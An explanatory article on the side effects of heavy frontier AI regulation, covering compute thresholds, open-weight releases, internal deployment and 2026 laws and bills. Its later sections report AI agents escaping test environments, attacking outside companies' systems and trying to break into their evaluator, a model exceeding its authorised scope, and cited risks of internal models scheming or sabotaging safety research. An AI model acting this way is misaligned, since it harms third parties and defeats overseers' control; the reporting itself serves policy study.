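# Side effects of heavy regulation of frontier AI

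## What counts as heavy regulation, and where the objections come from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their development. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this development, and governments have argued since 2023 over how much to regulate it. Targeted instruments are rules that apply to one kind of company, capability, use, harm or supply and leave other development alone. Heavy regulation places binding controls on frontier AI development itself, through licences, prior approval, caps on computing power or a pause, regardless of how the models are later used.

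Supporters of heavy regulation fear that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control. Many critics share at least some of these fears but think heavy regulation can defeat its own purpose by pushing work out of sight, keeping later systems out of the public's hands, and fixing in law the technical limits of the year it was written.

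### Six instruments, from light to heavy

The lightest rules are disclosure rules, which require the developer to publish how it manages severe risks and, with each new model, a report on the model's abilities and tests. Incident-reporting rules require the developer to tell a public agency within a deadline when something goes wrong. Audit rules require it to open its records and models to an independent examiner. Licensing, or prior approval, requires it to get the state's permission before it trains or releases a model, or before it operates at all. A cap on computing power limits the size of its training runs or data centres, and a pause or ban requires it to stop.

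The important change in this order comes between audit and prior approval. A developer subject to disclosure, reporting and audit may go ahead unless somebody intervenes, but one that needs a licence must wait for approval.

Emergency shutdown powers are close to that line. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final one would lapse after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower, since the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to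 halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California officials have proposed letting a shutdown take effect at once, with court review afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. None of the three powers would restrict development outside an emergency, so how heavy they are in practice would depend on how often officials used them.

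### The law at December 2026

Most frontier AI laws apply to developers based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legal duties begin above a set amount, called the compute threshold. The European Union's threshold for its strictest tier of general-purpose models is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, ten times as much, so their laws cover fewer models, as an article on Mondaq points out.

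| Measure | Trigger | Heaviest duty or power | Status at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest tier | Safety testing, incident reporting | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure, incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Disclosure, incident reporting | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
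| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Yearly outside audit | Enacted; audits begin January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Signature by six companies | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | Signed; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 FLOP; more duties by revenue and spending | Outside audit, emergency suspension | In House committee; sponsor reworking it |
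| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 FLOP | Federal testing before release | Proposed in 2025; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI; superintelligence | Prior approval, pause, permanent ban | Proposed in September 2026; not law |
| California, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Large frontier developers | Licensed auditors, shutdown orders, limits on AI that builds AI | Recommendations only |

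Only the first two rows bind a frontier developer today, and neither requires it to get permission. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and a large developer that fails to report or publish faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is lighter still because it is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An executive order of June 2026 provides for federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers may decline to take part (Newsday, 2026).

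The FRONTIER Act combines compute and financial triggers. It would cover companies that train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but the heavier duties depend on how much a company spends on AI development over 36 months. The threshold is $1 billion for the middle tier and $10 billion for the top one, and each tier also has a revenue test. Rules triggered by features of the company, such as its research spending, are called entity-based regulation. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The bill was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had relayed a report that Representative Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt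 only weaker state laws.

The heaviest regulations are still proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal department had written its rules. It would require every company building advanced AI to hold a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Casar said the bill also covers recursive self-improvement,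 the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which in its full form happens without human involvement. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter plan under which Congress itself would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Her plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The closest proposal in Congress to a cap on computing power is an indirect one, a bill Sanders introduced in the Senate in March 2026 that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards.

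In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the Sanders bill long odds in a Republican Congress. Voters have since given Democrats control of both chambers, so that judgment needs revisiting, though the bill is still a long way from becoming law. Neither American nor EU law yet requires developers to get a licence to train a frontier model, so nobody can observe what such a licence does. Critics and supporters both have to reason from lighter laws, other industries, and how companies behave when they expect a new law.

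### Where the objections come from

The worry about when to regulate predates frontier AI. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms, workers and customers have built around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Supporters of heavy regulation cite the second problem and want to act before the industry becomes hard to change, while critics cite the first and say that a legislature acting now will guess wrong. Collingridge himself preferred decisions that are easy to correct once a mistake shows, which would make the timing of a rule less important than how easily it can be changed.

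The case for licensing frontier models took shape in July 2023, when Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper identified three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly to others. Because these make problems hard to fix after release, the paper called for government involvement beforehand. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators a view of the work, and enforcement powers. Licences for deployment, or even for development, were among the options. The paper acknowledged that such a regime could burden innovation and entrench incumbents.

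Critics focused on those two concessions. A month earlier, after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had recommended licensing to the US Senate, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that licences would concentrate the market, while falling costs would put capable models within reach of more developers than a licensing office could police. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, responded directly to the July paper. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model once outsiders have full access to it, because it has no fixed list of uses. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore restrict the model to a few companies, which he said would concentrate power in their hands. Altman's support for licensing also raised suspicions of regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement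 are shaped to serve the regulated firms.

Much of this debate is about whether a remedy can still work after a model is released. If nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread, a check before release can prevent harm that no later rule could. If the same capability becomes cheap to reproduce within a year or two, the check delays the harm only that long, and the market concentration may last longer than the delay.

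State Senator Scott Wiener brought the dispute to a legislature with California's SB 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its best-known requirement was that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The bill's digest on LegiPlex also lists a yearly outside audit from 2026. Developers had to withhold any model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. They did not need a licence. Instead, they judged the risk themselves and answered to the attorney general if they judged it badly, which put SB 1047 just short of prior approval on the scale of instruments. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that opponents feared the bill would stifle innovation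 and crush the open-source community. That community depends on open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published so that others can run and modify it.

Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His closing argument, recorded in a California State Assembly analysis, was that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading and that "any framework for effectively regulating AI needs to keep pace with the technology itself."

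Newsom's later actions only partly fit those reasons. He convened a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which the Assembly analysis calls narrower than its predecessor and centred on transparency. SB 53 imposed lighter duties but kept the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticised.

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to study a shutdown requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as a change of position. Some of the resulting recommendations go beyond SB 1047. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists state licences for auditors and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents. Random Lengths News' *California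 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

### Three claims and what each must show

A side effect counts against a rule only if it occurs, the rule causes it, and it outweighs the harm that the rule prevents. Critics often show that a side effect occurs but assume that the rule caused it and that it outweighs the harm prevented.

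Displacement is the movement of work from settings where a rule applies or the public can see it to settings where the rule doesn't apply and the public can't see it. The work may move to private laboratories, other countries, or internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it. Finding such movement is easier than showing that a rule caused it. Companies also keep secrets to protect their profits and put data centres where electricity is cheap, so a critic has to show that the work would have stayed open, or stayed where it was, without the rule.

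Even proven displacement may leave a rule worth having. The leakage rate is the activity a rule causes elsewhere divided by the activity it prevents where it applies. Suppose a rule prevents 100 risky training runs at home and causes 30 abroad. The rate is 0.3, and the world has 70 fewer such runs. If each run abroad is *k* times as dangerous as a run at home, the rule still lowers total danger as long as the leakage rate stays below 1/*k*. With runs abroad twice as dangerous, the rule breaks even at a rate of one half. (The sum leaves out compliance costs and the benefits of the lost work, which a full account would add.)

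The second claim is about democratic oversight, meaning the public's power to know about, decide on, contest and reverse what is done with AI, through legislatures, courts and accountable agencies. Whether regulation weakens that oversight depends largely on what it is compared with. A licensing office that deals privately with five companies looks like a loss compared with an ideal of open public deliberation, but it may be a gain over the present, in which those companies make most of the same decisions alone. A critic therefore has to name the power that shrinks and say what the public would have had without the rule.

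Rule obsolescence occurs when a rule no longer picks out the systems or conduct it was written for. Two technical trends drive the worry. Algorithmic efficiency improves as better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Inference scaling improves a model's performance by spending more computing power when someone uses it, which a threshold on training compute does not count. TIME reported that the experts Newsom convened named inference scaling among the advances of the nine months after his veto. Still, an outdated threshold is an argument against heavy regulation only if lawmakers could not have made it adjustable and the outdated rule is worse than no rule. Such a threshold wastes an opportunity if it catches too few models and burdens harmless work if it catches too many.

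The displacement and obsolescence objections are also in tension, because a rule that no longer covers the important systems gives their developers little reason to leave. The same statute can have both effects at different times or on different firms, but a critic who raises both objections should specify when each applies.

Weighing a side effect against the harm prevented is the hardest of the three tests, because the harm is rare and very large. The FRONTIER Act refers to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In November 2026 Baker Botts observed that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. One event could reverse that record, so it does not show that controls would prevent nothing. But supporters cannot count an averted catastrophe as a benefit without estimating how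 likely it was and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood.

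## From open and academic research to large private labs

Heavy regulation could lead universities, start-ups and publishers of open weights in the regulating country to give up frontier work and leave it to a few large companies. It could impose costs that only large firms can afford, or duties that a developer cannot perform once it has published its weights.

### Fixed costs and impossible duties

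A developer needs lawyers, testers and security staff to comply with a licensing regime, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. A firm with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 million would spend 50 percent. The small firm would probably sell itself to a larger one, drop frontier work, or keep its models below the threshold for licensing. A university laboratory would have to pay for compliance out of its research grants. In practice the gap would be smaller, because some compliance costs grow with the number of models a company trains.

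Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no amount of money will let it switch off other people's copies, see how they are used or block their users. Critics raised this problem against the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Innovation Can’t Win*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the requirement problematic for open-weights models because anyone could modify them and run them anywhere. The bill's final text partly addressed the objection by limiting the definition of a full shutdown to copies the developer controlled. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care over many modified versions of their models, which is harder when they cannot see those versions.

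A 2026 Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). Anthropic could comply because it ran the models itself. Under the same order, a publisher of open weights could take down its download page, but copies people already had would still work. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

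Shutdown orders, duties to monitor users, and liability for what other people do with a model put open developers of any size at a disadvantage. Disclosure rules do not, since a company can publish a safety plan whether or not it publishes its model's weights.

### Howard's argument and a later version of it

Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be guaranteed safe. It predicts that a law requiring such a guarantee would confine the full model to a few companies and leave the public with a limited service, as was already the case in 2023, when people could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT but could not have the model itself.

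People inside the company still have the full model, so they can retrain it on new data, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model faster, while everyone else can do only what the service allows. Howard therefore expects the gap to widen with each generation. A licensing requirement would widen it further, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the existing models. He thinks the board granting permission could become the most powerful group in the world.

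Howard also does not expect the restriction to keep the models away from dangerous people. Weights are easy to copy, so criminals could steal them, and a rich company or a government could train its own model for about $100 million. Only people who obey the law and cannot afford a training run would be left without full access. Howard limits the argument to a world in which AI becomes extremely powerful. If progress stalls, he says, the rules would at worst be unnecessary and lead to some regulatory capture. He would rather regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly.

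Howard's argument is weakest where it assumes that regulation would require a guarantee of safety. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper he was answering, did suggest holding back the open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could demonstrate safe deployment. But regulators approve medicines that harm some patients, and a rule for AI could also tolerate some risk. Such a rule might let developers publish the weights of most models and make them withhold only a few. Howard's prediction would still partly hold, because the withheld models would be the strongest, and full access to those gives the greatest advantage.

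Ben Brooks took up that weaker form two years later. Brooks formerly led public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks*. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), observes that companies were settling on keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only less capable models openly. OpenAI had just released an open model, gpt-oss, two days before GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed.

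Brooks argues that regulation would reinforce this habit. Many bills exempt cheap or small models, which creates what he calls a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier. An open developer whose model exceeds the exemption limits faces uncertain liability for other people's misuse and lacks the controls that a closed developer could cite in its defence. He fears this would lead to "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential technology from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. Such adaptation was already common when Brooks wrote. Developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

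Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse and that a developer may be unable to withdraw one after discovering a danger. He would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. He objects to restrictions based on evidence he considers weak, so his position allows for tighter rules if the evidence improves.

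### Labs closed their models before any frontier law applied

Leading labs began closing their models before the EU and California rules took effect, which fits badly with the claim that regulation drove frontier work into private hands. OpenAI at first withheld the weights of GPT-2 in early 2019, when no government was proposing to license language models. By July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all keeping their best models closed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Howard himself complained in 2023 of commercial control over a research community that used to share its work.

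Companies sometimes act on a law they expect, so the reasons for later decisions are harder to determine. Meta cited "novel safety concerns" when it backed away from openness in 2025, and it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without the weights. SB 53 was in force by then, but its requirements are much the same for open and closed developers, so it gave Meta little reason to prefer either approach. Fear of future liability and a wish to charge for the model may both have contributed.

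Cost explains the absence of universities better than law does. Howard puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, already more than most universities could afford. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than 20 times as much training compute as GPT-4, though it labels the Grok estimate speculative. Brooks concedes that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models.

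### How far open models trail, and who makes them

The public still has access to capable models, even though the leading labs keep theirs closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. The change is too small to support much of an argument about regulation.

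The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that some testers run open models through outside hosting companies whose service may lower the scores, which would make the lag look larger than it is.

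Chinese companies make the best open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 led the open models in Epoch's May data with 151.6 points, against 140.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In August Stanford HAI described Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful open-weight models yet, and in October Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led Epoch's cyber ranking for open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

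Most of these developers are companies too, so open weights have spread access to frontier AI more than the ability to build it. Tsinghua University, listed in Epoch's data as a co-developer of GLM-4.6, is an exception. James Landay of Stanford HAI calls most of these releases "open distribution" because the developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. A researcher can run the model but cannot trace how its training data shaped its behaviour. Landay points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of published research that other scientists could examine and build on. Much of that openness disappeared even while weights were still available.

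### A partial test in China

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI, including model weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the draft's thresholds as 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. Foreign customers could still use certain AI services through a website or an app. A rule that restricts the weights but allows access to the service looks much like the one Howard predicted.

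The following month Alibaba released its new flagship Qwen model without weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot also weakened their models' offensive cyber skills, and that all these decisions followed a series of government signals about risk. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, even though the proposed ban was still a draft.

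The timing is suggestive, but Alibaba had withheld flagship weights before. It offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in September 2025, more than a year before the proposal, according to Epoch's data. The draft also did not require Alibaba to keep the new model closed. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), open-source technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. Alibaba released a smaller Qwen4 model openly in December.

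No study appears to have separated the effect of regulation on openness from the effects of training cost and commercial secrecy. A convincing study would compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it, before and after the law took effect, and count how many in each group stopped publishing weights. But so few companies train models of that size that a few decisions would determine the result. The evidence supports a more modest claim than critics usually make, which is that cost and secrecy concentrated frontier work first, and heavy regulation could make the concentration harder to undo.

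### Exemptions and public computing

Lawmakers can spare small firms the fixed costs by setting a revenue floor. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature raised the bill's floor from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections. With the hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million, this change would cut the heaviest burden on any covered firm from 5 percent of revenue to 1 percent. A smaller developer that passes the compute threshold must still report critical incidents, but its published report need only cover basics such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. One gap is that a start-up with billions in investment but few sales falls below the floor. The floor also does nothing for a large company that wants to publish weights.

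Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for a general-purpose model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's strictest tier, which covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Open developers of these models have the same duties as closed ones, including risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity, even though they can see much less of how people use their models.

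So far, it has been possible to build strong open models below that limit. Epoch's compute estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all leading open models when they came out, are between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Brooks notes that some open models have already crossed the EU threshold, and the largest new ones may follow. The exemption therefore doesn't cover the models he most wants to see released. The EU intended to exclude them, and this is his main objection.

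Universities that are exempt from regulation still need computing power to do frontier research. California's SB 53 proposes CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing, preferably within the University of California. The law creates a 14-member consortium to design it, but only once the legislature appropriates the money, and the design report is due by 1 January 2027. Even a well-funded cluster would struggle to match the largest private training runs, but it could let academics test and modify open models. It would also help with cost, which has kept more academics away from the frontier than regulation has. Landay wants universities to go further and build leading systems themselves, with the data and code open to inspection.

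### The case for restricting some open releases

The argument for restricting open models starts from the fact that a release can't be undone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the view that openly releasing some highly capable models could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. It also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who attributes talk of licences partly to large companies that would rather not compete with open source. In October 2023 researchers at MIT tested what a malicious user could learn from open models about making dangerous pathogens. They advised policymakers to prevent the spread of weights because users can remove the safeguards. AI as Normal Technology's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which describes the study, calls for more precise analysis. The useful comparison is between what someone could get from an open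 model and what the same person could get from a search engine or a closed model.

The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger now than when Brooks called for restraint. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models have also attacked outside systems, in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but their developers could cut off access afterwards.

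Restricting open releases would mostly give defenders more time. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive security work. If open models reach the same level six or seven months later, defenders have that long to find and repair weaknesses, and a rule that delayed the most dangerous open releases would give them longer. A few companies would also control the strongest tools for longer, which is easier to justify for a delay limited to one kind of danger than for a permanent ban on open frontier models.

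Few prominent participants now defend a blanket ban on open-weight models. Anthropic and Nvidia opposed one in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights, since people who download models need chips to run them. Researchers have proposed two middle courses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie each model's degree of openness to a risk assessment, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call for technical safeguards, new standards and better preparation by society.

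In December 2026, DeepSeek, one of the companies most associated with open weights, drew up a working set of safety conditions for releasing model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may release a model that is weaker than the best existing open model in a given area. A model that matches or exceeds the best open model needs further analysis and approval. If it reaches the global frontier, the company must document a sufficient safety margin before publishing the weights. DeepSeek tests the models without its online service's protections, because people who download them won't have those protections.

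The scheme allows most releases and bases each decision on how much the release would add to existing danger, which answers part of Howard's objection. It is also voluntary. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after publication. Under the document's terms, a company committee oversees the policy, and DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internally. A law built on the same tiers would have to specify who outside the company checks that record.

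## From public release to use inside the company

A developer that keeps a model's weights private usually still sells access to the model, but it can also keep the model off the market and use it only for its own work. Critics of heavy regulation expect more companies to do this where legal duties begin at release.

Suppose a law requires official approval before a model reaches customers, and approval takes six months. A company finishes a model in January and applies. While it waits, its staff use the model to write code, generate training data and run experiments, and by June they have built a better one. Customers still can't use either model, and the officials are still reviewing the older one.

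The law in this example lengthens the period in which only the company has the model. It does not cause the internal use, since a company can sell a model and use it at the same time. If capability improves at a steady rate *r* and the public waits a time *d* for each model, the public's best model trails the company's by *r* × *d*. If the rate doubles, a six-month wait leaves the public as far behind as a twelve-month wait did before. The company loses sales while it waits, so it will normally release the model unless compliance costs more than the sales are worth. Publishing a required safety report seldom costs that much, but a slow or unpredictable licence could.

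Some supporters of heavy regulation also think that rules attached to release come late, but they want to move the rules earlier rather than drop them. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that a model that fails its release tests already exists inside the laboratory, where somebody could steal it or deploy it by accident. The essay therefore proposes that governments decide which systems are too risky to build at all.

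### The risks of a model that stays inside

Keeping a model inside the company prevents some harm, because there is no public service for criminals to misuse and the developer can switch the model off. But staff often work with a less restrained version than customers would get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, because they are more useful for research. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

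*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, is a standard source on the risks of using AI inside the company that develops it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite it in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* for the danger that a model could exploit its access to weights and training pipelines, or scheme to pursue goals its developers did not intend. They also cite it for the concern that a few insiders could misuse a very capable system with nobody outside to stop them.

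A fault in an internal model can later affect the public even if the model is never released. Charnock and colleagues describe how a misaligned or compromised model that does AI research could distort safety results, plant weaknesses in code, or poison the training data of its successor. A model that speeds up research may also be worth more to a thief than any model on sale, but Kwon and Casper observe that strong protections against theft, such as cutting development systems off from the internet, slow a company down while its rivals keep going.

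### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared three sets of rules and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps in scope, timing and what officials can find out.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | What prompts a new assessment? | What officials learn about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably, once a company puts a system into service for its own use | A material change, as the company judges it | A high-level safety framework; serious incidents |
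| California SB 53 | Yes, for large developers, but "extensive" use has no definition | The calendar, each quarter, and the company's own criteria | Confidential risk summaries; incidents, usually within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Confidential risk summaries; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Developers must take part in testing, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Yearly plan updates to Congress | Code, data and weights, if officials ask |

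The scope of the EU rules depends on how one reads several provisions together. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its "own use", but it mentions general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. Under a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system in service. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. Important parts of this reading remain untested.

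Laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. They must also review their assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither state defines "extensively", so a company whose engineers rely on a new model every day could still describe that use as development. Both laws also require companies to publish reports when they release a model, but not when they start using one internally.

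The timing gap arises because internal models change continually. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with new training, tools and connections to other systems. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to solving this, because added tools or computing power can trigger an update. But the provider still decides whether the change undermines its earlier safety case.

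When a model is used only inside the company, officials also lack the information that a public release produces. Customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it, and competitors compare it with their own. Without this information, officials may not know what to ask for. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, but the department would first have to know that the company had trained a model large enough for the law to apply. New York's register helps by identifying developers, but it doesn't list their internal models. Kwon and Casper contrast the oversight of internal models with that of nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and medicines, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

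Their paper is a close reading of legal texts and documents no company that used one of these gaps to escape a duty.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press accounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the agents as attacking targets nobody had assigned and trying to break into the system evaluating them, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He said similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic.

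The attack harmed an outside company even though the system that carried it out had not been released, and the victim announced it before the developer had traced it. It also exposes a problem with rules that begin at internal *deployment*, because these agents were under test and a company could argue that testing comes before any deployment. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks, though whether SB 53 covered them is a separate question.

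Two months after the break-in, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi lists among that week's new models in *AI #195*. If GPT-6.2 Astra was trained from the same base model, customers received a model derived from one they never had a chance to examine. That need not be sinister, because a developer would also use further training to try to fix the fault.

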